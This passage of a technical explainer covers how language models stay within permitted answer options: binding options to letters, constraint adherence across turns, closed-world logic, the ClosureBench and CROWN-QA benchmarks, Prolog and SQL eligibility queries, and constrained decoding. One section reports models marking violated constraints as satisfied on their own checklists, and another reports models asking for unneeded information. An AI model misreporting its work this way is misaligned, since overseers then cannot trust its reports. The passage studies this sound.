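They also found that listing the labels in the instructions worked about as well as giving examples for three of the four models. For the two GPT-3.5 models, it brought every reply into the readable set, so examples could add little. Choosing examples that resembled the new text improved discrimination, but fewer replies landed in the permitted set when all the examples had the same label, so examples should cover several labels. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and more recent results from Pourhanifeh and colleagues were mixed.

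### From the winning option to its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a model has to find the right option and then write the letter that stands for it. Researchers call the second step *binding*, and they can look for each step inside the model.

A model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Parts of the layers called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the hidden state at the last token determines the score of each possible next token.

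Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on school science questions with four options. They trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that try to read one fact from a hidden state. The probes suggest this order of events:

1. At the line break after each option, the hidden state already carries information about whether the model will choose that option.
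2. After the last option, and before the prompt reaches "Answer:", a probe can tell which option will win.
3. Close to the point where the model writes its answer, a probe can tell which letter it will write.

The second and third steps could be the same thing, since the first option is normally A, the second B, and so on. To separate them, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the options in place. Without retraining, the probe after the last option still found the winning option's position but not its new letter. The probe near the answer found the letter but not the position.

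A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Wong and colleagues took the part of the hidden state that their probe reads and copied it from one run into another. Copying it after the last option barely affected the answer, but copying it at the final token before the letter strongly affected it. So a record of the winning option appears early, but the record that controls the answer appears just before the model writes the letter.

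The two stages partly overlap. When the letters had moved, Wong and colleagues also copied the signal for whether a single option is correct. Copying it to the option with the same letter restored 87% of the original effect in Llama and 45% in Qwen, while copying it to the option with the same content restored almost nothing. The letters must therefore already matter somewhat while the model reads the options.

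Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, examined the last part of the process in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One of their tasks gives the answer away, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", so that the only difficulty is binding. They located the important layers like this:

1. Run the question with "yellow" as option A.
2. Run it again with "yellow" as option B, and save the hidden state at the last token after each layer.
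3. Repeat the first run, but replace the hidden state after one layer with the saved one.
4. See whether the answer changes from A to B, and repeat for every layer.

In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the replacement took effect at layer 24 through a single attention head. Later layers, especially 26 and 29, then raised the chosen letter's score. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 attention heads noticeably affected the letters' scores. The feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer, raised the scores of all the answer letters without favouring the right one, as expected if it pushes the model towards the option set.

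The most direct evidence against a boundary comes from tests with unusual letters as labels. When the options were Q, Z, R and X, two of the three models at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. They switched abruptly to the listed letters in late layers, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. With the more familiar labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the probability of A to D stayed negligible.

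If these models first checked which options were permitted, we wouldn't expect them to promote letters that aren't on the list. The late switch could be a check that only applies at the end. But in Kapiczyński's experiments, the model often still gave deleted labels as its final answer, so any such check is unreliable, at least in a small fine-tuned model.

Worked examples also affect this stage. With three examples in the prompt, Olmo's chosen letter ended up with nearly all of the probability. Without examples it didn't, although the model was about as accurate at choosing among the four letters. Long and colleagues found the same pattern in the replies, where examples helped the model stay within the option set more than they helped it choose.

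Each stage could go wrong in its own way:

| Stage | Possible failure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best option | Another option wins | A permitted but wrong answer | Tested: models that handle the colour task well still make mistakes on harder questions |
| Binding it to a letter | The right option gets the wrong letter | A permitted but wrong answer | Tested: some models could always copy the colour but did badly when they had to give its letter |
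| Raising the letter's score | A familiar but unlisted letter stays ahead | An out-of-set answer | Inferred: Wiegreffe and colleagues traced only questions that the models got right |
| Writing a label made of words | An unlisted synonym wins | An out-of-set answer | Inferred from surface form competition: both circuit studies used single symbols |

The last row matters most for the shop, whose labels are words. A letter has no synonyms, so giving each option a letter should leave fewer likely answers outside the set. The figures from Mondal and colleagues fit this: 3.2% of answers fell outside the set with letters and 11.8% with named options, though the two scenarios differ in other ways. But the model then has to bind each option to its letter, and a binding error is harder to notice because the wrong letter is also a permitted answer.

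### Repeating a rule and following it

A model might answer outside the permitted options because it has lost track of the instructions. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this explanation on longer tasks. Seven models each wrote a research proposal from a brief with five to eight hard constraints, such as limits on resources. Over six turns, the user pressed for changes with messages such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".

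After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to repeat the constraints. The brief was still in the conversation, so this tests whether the model can find and repeat the constraints, not whether it remembers them. It nearly always could, and every final restatement that didn't hit the length limit was at least 80% accurate.

The proposals often broke the constraints anyway. Kruthof calls the share of conversations with an accurate restatement but a non-compliant proposal the *knows-but-violates* rate. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested. These are the rates for five of the seven models:

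| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges' estimates of how common the problem is differ widely, but all show adherence falling under pressure. The rate also counts any constraint that a proposal stretches, even slightly, and these milder cases made up 91.1% of the total with Opus as judge. The most useful figures may be those from human raters, who found an outright violation in 7.7% of the proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

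The prompts asked the models to include a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. Across five of the models, a judge found 282 cases where a proposal departed from a constraint. The models listed the constraint in most of these cases, nearly always marked it as satisfied, and never flagged a problem. Making the models go over the brief again after turns 2 and 4 reduced the rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B.

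These rates probably overstate the problem for a task like the shop's. Writing a long proposal gives a model many chances to break a rule. The models also failed to satisfy only 2.5% of prohibitions, compared with 19.8% of resource limits, and a rule against using unlisted labels is closer to a prohibition.

Kruthof doesn't claim to know the mechanism. Repeating a constraint may only require copying it from the prompt, while following it may require the constraint to outweigh the latest request when they conflict. This would be consistent with the latest request pushing the model away from the constraint, but nobody has examined the models' internals during these conversations.

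Mondal and colleagues found a similar gap in a single reply. They gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics that imply a hospital worker has about a 15% chance of burnout and about an 11% chance of anxiety. When asked for the chance of anxiety as a multiple-choice question, the model assigned 99.96% probability to the right answer. But when it had to complete a sentence saying which condition was most likely, it assigned 99.08% to anxiety. Both conditions were permitted answers, so the model answered wrongly but stayed within the option set. The result still shows that a model can compute a fact correctly when asked and fail to use it when writing.

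The reverse also happens. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned from 900 recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, for example garlic with asafoetida. Another learned by reinforcement, with a higher reward the more of the five ingredients a recipe left out. Neither saw the rule itself. Agarwal then tested both on 100 new dishes:

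| Measure | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes where it says a chef would use at least one of the five | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

Training made the model follow the rule but left it less able to name what it was avoiding. The fall in the second row is less dramatic than it looks, because the untrained model had no such rule to report, and its 0.48 must come from ordinary answers that happened to mention one of the five. More importantly, learning the rule did not raise the figure.

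The reason, judging by the third row, seems to be that the model learned to suppress five words in any context, even when describing what other people cook. A model that rarely writes "garlic" can't easily say that it avoids garlic. Agarwal tried to correct this by rewarding the model for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes and including them in a chef's, but compliance fell to about 3%. Agarwal also added 20 examples that named all five ingredients to the recipe training, but the model still named only 0.16 of the five on average.

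Agarwal also trained probes to predict from the hidden state, before the model starts writing, which ingredients a recipe will leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, only 6.4 points better than the 77.4% from always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Nearly all of the gain came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between dishes. The probe may just have detected the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish has no soy sauce with or without a ban. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes more accurately than the probe did, at 87.8%.

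The probe also used recipes that apparently came from a different model or prompt, so its result provides little evidence about how the trained models store the ban. Garlic was missing from only 19% of those recipes, but a model that leaves out all five ingredients in about 90% of recipes must leave out each one at least that often.

The study covers only one small model, five ingredients and one kind of task, and larger models may retain more of their ability to report what training taught them. Still, it suggests an explanation for the result with deleted labels in Kapiczyński's experiment, which also used a small fine-tuned Llama model. Training may have tied certain requests directly to certain labels, so the list in the prompt had little influence on the answer.

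## Can a model treat a list as complete?

When Kapiczyński deleted a label from the prompt, the model had to infer from the label's absence that it was no longer allowed, because nothing in the prompt banned it. This inference is sound only if the list is complete. An official ballot lists every candidate, so someone missing from it is not a candidate, but a news story about the race may leave some candidates out.

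Database researchers worked out the logic of missing entries in the 1970s, and three benchmarks from 2026 show how well language models apply it.

### What a missing entry means

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described two ways to interpret missing information in a database. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any fact that is neither stored nor derivable counts as false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, then the flight doesn't connect them. Under the *open-world assumption*, the missing entry leaves it unknown whether the flight connects them.

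In another of Reiter's examples, a database covers four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). Its four facts are that a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If the question is who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d. The open-world answer is an empty list, because nothing in the database proves that anyone does not teach B. To answer every question like this under the open-world reading, somebody would also have to store the eight negative facts. Most subjects have far more negative facts than positive ones. The shop can't list every label it forbids either, so its prompt depends on a closed-world reading.

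Formally, the closed-world assumption adds a negative fact for everything that the database $D$ cannot prove:

$$D^{*} = D \cup \{\neg P(c) : D \nvdash P(c)\}$$

Here $P$ is a property such as "has withdrawn", $c$ is a name in the database, and $\nvdash$ means "does not prove". The system then answers questions from $D^{*}$.

The closed-world assumption, that whatever a database can't prove is false, only works if the database's coverage has no gaps, as Reiter stressed. It can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records that either Castro or Dahl has withdrawn, but not which. It can't prove that Castro withdrew or that Dahl did, so the assumption adds that neither has, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this never happens in a consistent *Horn* database, where no entry asserts more than one positive fact, which rules out either-or entries like this one.

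Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) described a procedure in which a computer may infer "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. These conclusions follow logically if the stored facts and rules fully define each property, with no cases missing. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, uses this kind of negation.

### Why an option set needs a closed domain too

The formula above adds negative facts only about names that are already in the database. Suppose the shop's system stores four labels: `billing`, `delivery`, `returns` and `exchanges`, which the shop has retired. Only the first three are marked as permitted. The closed-world assumption makes `exchanges` forbidden, but it adds nothing about `damaged-item`, which the system has never stored. Excluding that label takes the *domain closure axiom*, which states that nothing exists except the listed items:

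$$\forall x\,(x = \text{billing} \lor x = \text{delivery} \lor x = \text{returns} \lor x = \text{exchanges})$$

In *Logic and Databases*, Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas (1984) name three assumptions behind ordinary database queries: the closed-world assumption, the *unique name assumption* that different names refer to different things, and the assumption that nothing exists beyond what the database names. In their example, Jean and Paul are full professors, Andre is an associate professor and Pierre is an assistant professor. The answer to "Who is not a full professor?" is Andre and Pierre, but only if nobody else exists.

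The same problem affects a prompt that defines its options by exclusion. "Name anyone who has not withdrawn" admits everyone with no withdrawal on record, including people who never entered the contest. "Name anyone on the ballot who has not withdrawn" avoids this by limiting the options to people on the ballot. Gallaire and colleagues point out that a query that restricts its own range in this way doesn't need the axiom.

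Many tasks combine complete and incomplete information. An official ballot lists every candidate, but a newspaper's list of withdrawals may be missing some. *Local closure* applies the closed-world reading only to the kinds of fact that have been declared complete and leaves everything else open. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden et al., 1994) used it in a planning program for a Unix software agent. In a fully open world, the planner could not determine what "all" covered or when a lookup was redundant. With local closure, it could record that its list of files in one folder was complete without assuming the same about other folders.

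### When the prompt states what is complete

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models can follow these rules when the prompt spells them out. In one scenario, a service may deploy if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the prompt gives no information about approval. The model must say whether Service F may deploy.

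| Rule in the prompt | Kinds of fact declared complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown |
| Closed world | All | False |
| Local closure | Approvals and permissions to deploy | False |

The right answer comes from a fixed procedure:

1. Apply the rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. If the statement in question follows, it is true.
2. If it doesn't follow but the prompt explicitly denies it, it is false.
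3. If neither applies, the fact is missing. It is unknown in an open world and false in a closed one. Under local closure, it is false if the prompt declares that kind of fact complete, and otherwise unknown.

The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each under all three rules, which makes 960 questions. In 128 scenarios, the answer comes from the first two steps, so the rule makes no difference. In the other 192, called core scenarios, changing the rule can change the answer. A model gets credit for a core scenario only if it answers all three versions correctly. These are averages over three runs:

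| Model | All questions | Core scenarios | Local closure, should be false | Local closure, should be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 57.0% | 100% |
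| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.7% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide because so many questions don't depend on the rule. A program that treated every missing fact as unknown would score 70% overall and 0% on the core scenarios. (The paper also lists a baseline with 90% overall and 0% on core scenarios. Both figures can't be right, since failing all 192 core scenarios takes at least 192 wrong answers, which caps the overall score at 80%.)

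Local closure was the hardest rule, and models usually failed it by answering "unknown" when the prompt had declared that kind of fact complete. This mistake explains every failure by Mistral Medium on the core scenarios. It failed about 41 of them, and it missed about 41 of the 96 local-closure questions whose answer was "false". Local closure takes an extra step because the model has to check whether the prompt lists that kind of fact as complete. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear.

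The same mistake can lead to unnecessary work. In another version of the test, models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the missing fact counted as false and the right action was to deny, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium asked for more information 21% to 23% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so 46% of the time. An assistant that does this would ask a manager whether an approval exists even though it isn't on the complete list of approvals.

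Belardinelli and colleagues also changed the rule during a conversation, first treating no kinds of fact as complete, then all kinds, then only some. If the last rule still covered the fact in question, the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these cases, Mistral Medium in 33% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%. When a system edits its option set mid-conversation, restating the whole set and repeating that it is complete may be safer.

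### When the model has to infer completeness

Most documents don't indicate which of their contents are complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a benchmark that tests whether models can work this out. (This is not the Min whose study of worked examples appears above.) The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same question and facts, and only the description of the source differs.

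In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions show the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In the first version, the titles come from the conference's "master index", so the right answer is "no". In the second, they come from the "highlights digest", which leaves papers out, so the right answer is "unknown". In half of the pairs, the second source is incomplete in this way. In the other half, it is complete but too narrow, such as an index of the main track when the question is about all tracks.

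A model can make two mistakes here. It can answer "no" when the source doesn't justify it, or "unknown" when the source does justify a "no". The table gives both rates, in that order, for five kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
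| Rule, with "unknown" as the default when unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second pass to check the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Without a stated rule, all three models were more likely to give an unjustified "no". Stating the rule and asking for reasoning helped overall, but other changes mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other. For example, the second pass cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers to 9%, but Qwen then answered "unknown" to 42% of the questions that had a definite answer.

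The clearest failure came when only the type of source showed whether the list was complete. Across the four main prompts, the models were right 82% to 100% of the time when the source was complete, but only 0% to 28% when it was partial. They treated an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary" much like a "definitive index". The correct answers come from how the pairs were designed, not from human readers, so it would be useful to know how often people make the same mistake.

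Min, Edemacu and colleagues also asked the models to describe what the question covered, describe what the source covered, and then judge whether the source was complete enough. When the final judgement was wrong, the earliest error was most often in the description of the source (45% of wrong judgements for Haiku, 50% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma).

With real conference proceedings, the models again had more trouble with partial lists than with lists that were complete but covered too narrow a range. When given the rule and asked to reason, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 98% of the narrow lists but only 28% of the partial ones. The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Qwen was given the rule but not asked to reason, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even when it had the full index.

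### Why the two benchmarks find opposite errors

Models tend to treat complete information as incomplete in ClosureBench and incomplete information as complete in CROWN-QA. The most likely reason is that ClosureBench states what is complete, while CROWN-QA often leaves the model to infer it. In both cases, the model may be overlooking the information about completeness and giving whatever answer the rest of the prompt suggests. ClosureBench prompts look like formal logic, where the natural answer is "unknown" if a fact hasn't been stated or derived, whereas CROWN-QA prompts look like ordinary lists, where the natural answer is "no" if an item is missing.

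CROWN-QA supports part of this explanation. Some of its pairs state whether the list is complete, and with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both halves of those pairs right 95% to 100% of the time. When they had to infer completeness from the type of source, they got both halves right 6% to 15% of the time. So these models can use the information when it is explicit, but they rarely infer it from a phrase such as "highlights digest".

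Some evidence also suggests that the fallback depends on the format. In the main ClosureBench test, DeepSeek V4 Flash never treated an open kind of fact as closed under local closure. But when the evidence came from one complete source and one partial source, it treated a gap in the partial source as conclusive in 30% of the relevant cases. No model was tested on both benchmarks, so differences between the models could explain some of the contrast.

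For the shop, this means stating that the list is complete and what it is complete for, as in "these are all the labels in use, and any other label is invalid". A chatbot that searches the web for election candidates has a harder task, because it may find a page that names three candidates without saying whether there is a fourth. The CROWN-QA results suggest that it may treat those three as the only candidates.

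### How far frontier models solve the logic

Neither benchmark tested the strongest models. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) did include frontier models in NAF-Bench, which tests whether a model can follow a stated meaning of "not". The choice of meaning matters when rules refer to each other in a loop. Suppose Eriksen may stand if Fofana is not standing, Fofana may stand if Eriksen is not standing, and there are no other rules. Either could stand without the other, so whether Eriksen counts as standing depends on which meaning of "not" the model is told to use.

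| Reading of "not" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Credulous: true if it holds in at least one consistent outcome | Yes |
| Skeptical: true only if it holds in every consistent outcome | No |
| Well-founded: true, false or undefined | Undefined |
| Prolog's negation as failure | The program never finishes |

NAF-Bench states much longer rule sets of this kind in words and uses solver programs to compute the correct answer under each reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 questions in the main test correctly. The older o4-mini scored 98% to 100% on three of the readings but 81% on the well-founded one, where it tended to answer "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. Reordering the rules also changed these models' answers in more than half of cases.

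So the best models can follow a stated rule about missing information, at least for rule sets of this size, but the prompt has to specify which rule applies. When it didn't, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers on all 120 rule sets, but those answers didn't fully match any of the four readings.

### Computing the eligible candidates

A program can also apply the rule before the model sees any options. Take the leadership contest from earlier, which is open to anyone over 35 who has not withdrawn. The ballot, the ages and the rule fit into a few lines of Prolog:

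```prolog
:- dynamic withdrawn/1.

on_ballot(adeyemi).
on_ballot(brandt).
on_ballot(castro).
on_ballot(dahl).

age(adeyemi, 52).
age(brandt, 34).
age(castro, 47).
age(dahl, 61).

eligible(X) :- on_ballot(X), age(X, A), A > 35, \+ withdrawn(X).
```

The last line means that X is eligible if X is on the ballot, X has an age A over 35, and Prolog cannot prove that X has withdrawn. The symbol `\+` is Clark's negation as failure. The first line allows the list of withdrawals to be empty without causing an error.

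The query `findall(X, eligible(X), L)` collects everyone who passes. It returns Adeyemi, Castro and Dahl, and leaves out Brandt, who is 34. Now suppose Castro withdraws, and somebody adds one line to the records:

```prolog
withdrawn(castro).
```

Castro still passes the ballot and age checks, but Prolog can now prove the withdrawal, so the last condition fails. The same query returns only Adeyemi and Dahl. The system puts those two names in the prompt with the question of which is more likely to win. The model no longer needs anyone's age or up-to-date information about withdrawals.

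If the records are in an ordinary database, a short SQL query does the same job:

```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM candidates c
WHERE c.age > 35
  AND NOT EXISTS
    (SELECT 1 FROM withdrawals w WHERE w.name = c.name);
```

The model might still write "Castro", a name it could know from training. To prevent that, the system can also pass the computed names to the decoder, which blocks everything else. If the query returns nobody, the system should handle this itself instead of asking the model to choose.

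When the rules change often or arrive as ordinary text, a model can write the program. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets a model write Prolog, run it and correct any errors. On 400 logic puzzles written in simple English, GPT-4.1 answered 76.2% correctly by itself and 100% with Prolog. The reasoning model o4-mini got 99.8% without Prolog, but took 11.3 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.2 for GPT-4.1 with Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less from Prolog because it already scored 98.8% alone.

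Prolog's advantage was clearer on 200 harder puzzles with an unusual meaning of "not". A negated condition in a rule depended only on the starting facts, even if the rules later proved the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% with extended reasoning and 100% with Prolog, while o4-mini scored 94% and GPT-4.1 with Prolog scored 99%. However, the Prolog instructions explained exactly how to code this kind of "not", so the result shows that Prolog applies an unusual rule reliably once it is in the program, but not that a model would find the right translation without help.

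### How a computed set can be wrong

Prolog applies a badly translated rule as written. If a model writes `A >= 35` where the contest requires candidates to be over 35, the program runs without an error and admits people aged exactly 35. Bao and colleagues also had open-weight models translate 44 rule sets for a solver. Accuracy under the well-founded reading rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder 32B, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 32B and from 49% to 74% for Llama3-8B, leaving out replies with no usable answer. But at 74%, about 11 of the 42 Llama3-8B programs that ran gave a wrong answer, and checking that a program runs would not have caught any of them.

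Even the order of the conditions can matter. If `\+ withdrawn(X)` came first in the eligibility rule, X would not yet stand for a particular candidate. Prolog would then check whether anyone had withdrawn, and after the first withdrawal it would exclude every candidate. A test run before that withdrawal would not reveal the problem. It is safer to write the rule once, have a person review it and test it on awkward cases, such as a candidate who is exactly 35 and one who has withdrawn, than to have a model write a new program for every request.

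The records can also be incomplete, and under the closed-world assumption the effect depends on which entry is missing. If Dahl's age is missing, Dahl drops off the list, even though Dahl is eligible. If Castro's withdrawal is missing, Castro stays on it. In general, a gap in a required fact removes people who should be eligible, and a gap in a disqualifying fact keeps people who should not be. One more rule finds the missing ages:

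```prolog
age_missing(X) :- on_ballot(X), \+ age(X, _).
```

No similar rule can find missing withdrawals, because a candidate who hasn't withdrawn looks the same in the records as one whose withdrawal nobody has entered. The only remedy is a better source, such as an election office that updates its list on a known schedule. The system should also rerun the query for each request so the list doesn't go out of date.

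Names can cause the same error. If the ballot has `castro` and the withdrawal file has `m_castro`, Prolog treats them as different people, and the withdrawn candidate stays eligible. Giving each candidate one official ID number and using it in every table avoids this. The program can then add the printed name when it builds the prompt.

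## How does constrained decoding rule out answers outside the set?

Before the decoder picks each token, constrained decoding removes every token that cannot lead to a permitted answer. This brings the probability of unlisted labels to zero, whereas an instruction can only make them less probable. Constrained decoding works with any model whose token scores the program can change, and it needs no further training.

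### A tree of permitted labels

Suppose the shop now sorts returns into three queues: `return`, `return_damaged` and `return_unwanted`. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, makes `return` the first token of all three. A *prefix tree* stores the labels by merging their shared beginnings:

```
start ── return ─┬─ end of reply
                 ├─ _damaged ─── end of reply
                 └─ _unwanted ── end of reply
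```

The decoder then works through the tree:

1. Begin at the start of the tree.
2. Let the model score the whole vocabulary as usual.
3. Look up the tokens that branch from the current position. These form the mask. The token that ends the reply is among them only where a label is complete.
4. Set every other score to minus infinity and apply softmax.
5. Pick a token, by sampling or by greedy choice, and follow its branch.
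6. Repeat from step 2 until the decoder picks the end of the reply.

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the blocked tokens get a probability of exactly zero. The others keep their proportions and grow until they add up to 1. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, write the new probabilities in essentially this form:

$$\tilde{p}(v \mid q) = \frac{p(v \mid q)}{\sum_{w \in A(q)} p(w \mid q)} \quad \text{if } v \in A(q), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

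Here $q$ is the part of the label written so far, and $A(q)$ is the mask at that point. For the message about the cracked kettle, the steps might look like this:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Mask | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `return` 55%, `damaged` 30%, others 15% | `return` | `return` 100% |
| `return` | `_damaged` 45%, `_broken` 25%, end 15%, `_unwanted` 4%, others 11% | `_damaged`, `_unwanted`, end | `_damaged` 70%, end 23%, `_unwanted` 6% |
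| `return_damaged` | end 98%, others 2% | end | end 100% |

Without the mask, this model would answer outside the option set about 65% of the time. The mask prevents this because every branch leads to a label and the reply can end only where a label ends. The rule about endings also distinguishes `return` from the longer labels that begin with it. A program that stopped as soon as the text matched any label would always stop at `return` and never reach the longer ones.

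The mask has to come before top-k or top-p. If top-p runs first, it may discard every permitted token. Renormalising at each step can change how often the model picks each permitted label, which the next section covers.

Only one token is possible in the first and third rows, so a program can write it without running the model. This can make constrained decoding faster than ordinary generation. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several engines, the programs that compute masks, on simple function-call schemas. The median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds for the model alone, 6.4 with Guidance, which skips ahead in this way, and about 30 with either llama.cpp or Outlines.

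### Patterns and nested formats

Some option sets are too large to list. Any decimal number or any year in the 1900s follows a pattern, which programmers write as a *regular expression*. For example, `19[0-9]{2}` matches 1900 to 1999. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, turn such a pattern into a *finite-state machine*, a fixed set of states with arrows that show where each character leads. (A prefix tree is a simple machine of this kind.)

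Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask removes only `A`. If the model picks `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so only `42` and `1` remain. If it picks `1`, all four numeric tokens remain.

Checking every token at every step is slow, since even the old GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf instead list in advance the tokens the machine can read from each state. Finding the mask then takes one lookup on average, regardless of vocabulary size. A token must also leave a way to finish, so *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) counts a token as valid only if the machine can still reach a permitted ending after it.

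Most applications need the label inside JSON, a text format made of named fields. A JSON list can contain other lists, nested to any depth. A finite-state machine can't track unlimited nesting because its number of states is fixed. A *pushdown automaton* adds a stack, which records the structures that are still open. The automaton adds an entry to the stack when a list opens and removes the top entry when that list closes.

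The stack can grow without limit, so no program can prepare a mask for every possible stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this problem because few tokens depend on the whole stack. One that does is `]}` when the model is writing a list. This token closes the list and then the object around it, so the engine must check deeper in the stack that the list is directly inside an object. With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens depended on the deeper stack. Checking in advance what can follow each grammar rule cut this to 120. The engine looks up the validity of all other tokens in a prepared table.

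The shop doesn't need a stack. Its schema has a fixed depth, so a finite-state machine is enough.

### When tokens and labels do not line up

Option sets consist of characters, but models generate tokens. *SGLang* (2023) identifies the lack of a one-to-one match between the two as the main difficulty in constrained decoding. For example, `returns` might be a single token, or `return` followed by `s`. A prefix tree built from only one of these tokenizations blocks the other, which is harmless if the model normally uses the one in the tree.

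Spaces are easy to mishandle when building the tree. Many tokenizers give `returns` a different token when it has a space in front. If the prompt ends in "Label:", the model may put nearly all its probability on the version with the space. If the tree lacks that version, the decoder will still produce a permitted label, but it has to choose among tokens to which the model gave very low probability, and their ranking may be a poor guide to the right label.

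A single token can also cover the end of one grammatical element and the start of the next. In Willard and Louf's example, a model is writing the Python line `def foo(): pass`, and the token `oo(` finishes the function's name and opens the bracket. An engine has to accept this token even though it spans two parts of the grammar. Some tokens end in the middle of a character, so Dong and colleagues' automaton reads bytes.

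Blocking a token can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the model would answer `89,000` but the format allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model might then write `890000`, which fits the format but is ten times too large.

### Scoring every label, or using short codes

A program can calculate the model's probability for each permitted label and select the most probable one. The model writes nothing, so an answer outside the set is impossible. Many of the multiple-choice studies described earlier used this method.

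In the kettle example, assuming that the model also ends the reply 98% of the time after `return_unwanted`, the scores are:

- `return_damaged`: $0.55 \times 0.45 \times 0.98 = 24.3\%$
- `return`: $0.55 \times 0.15 = 8.3\%$
- `return_unwanted`: $0.55 \times 0.04 \times 0.98 = 2.2\%$

The program picks `return_damaged`. It can also check the total of the three scores, which is only 35%, a sign that the model would usually have written something else. Constrained decoding also computes this warning sign, but the finished reply doesn't include it.

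The drawback of scoring every label is that the computation grows with the number of labels. At eBay's 250 requests a second, 112 topics would require 28,000 label scores a second, although the model can process the prompt once for all the labels for a message. Longer labels tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. The program must also get the model's probabilities for text that the program supplies, which is easiest when the shop runs the model itself.

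Replacing the labels with one-token codes such as A, B and C reduces the computation both methods need. The mask then leaves the model only one real choice, and a single pass through the model scores all the codes. A lookup table turns the chosen code back into a label. Using codes does introduce the risk of a binding error, described earlier.

Codes still need a mask or a scoring program to guarantee a permitted answer. In Li and colleagues' recommendation study, for example, the model invented ID numbers.

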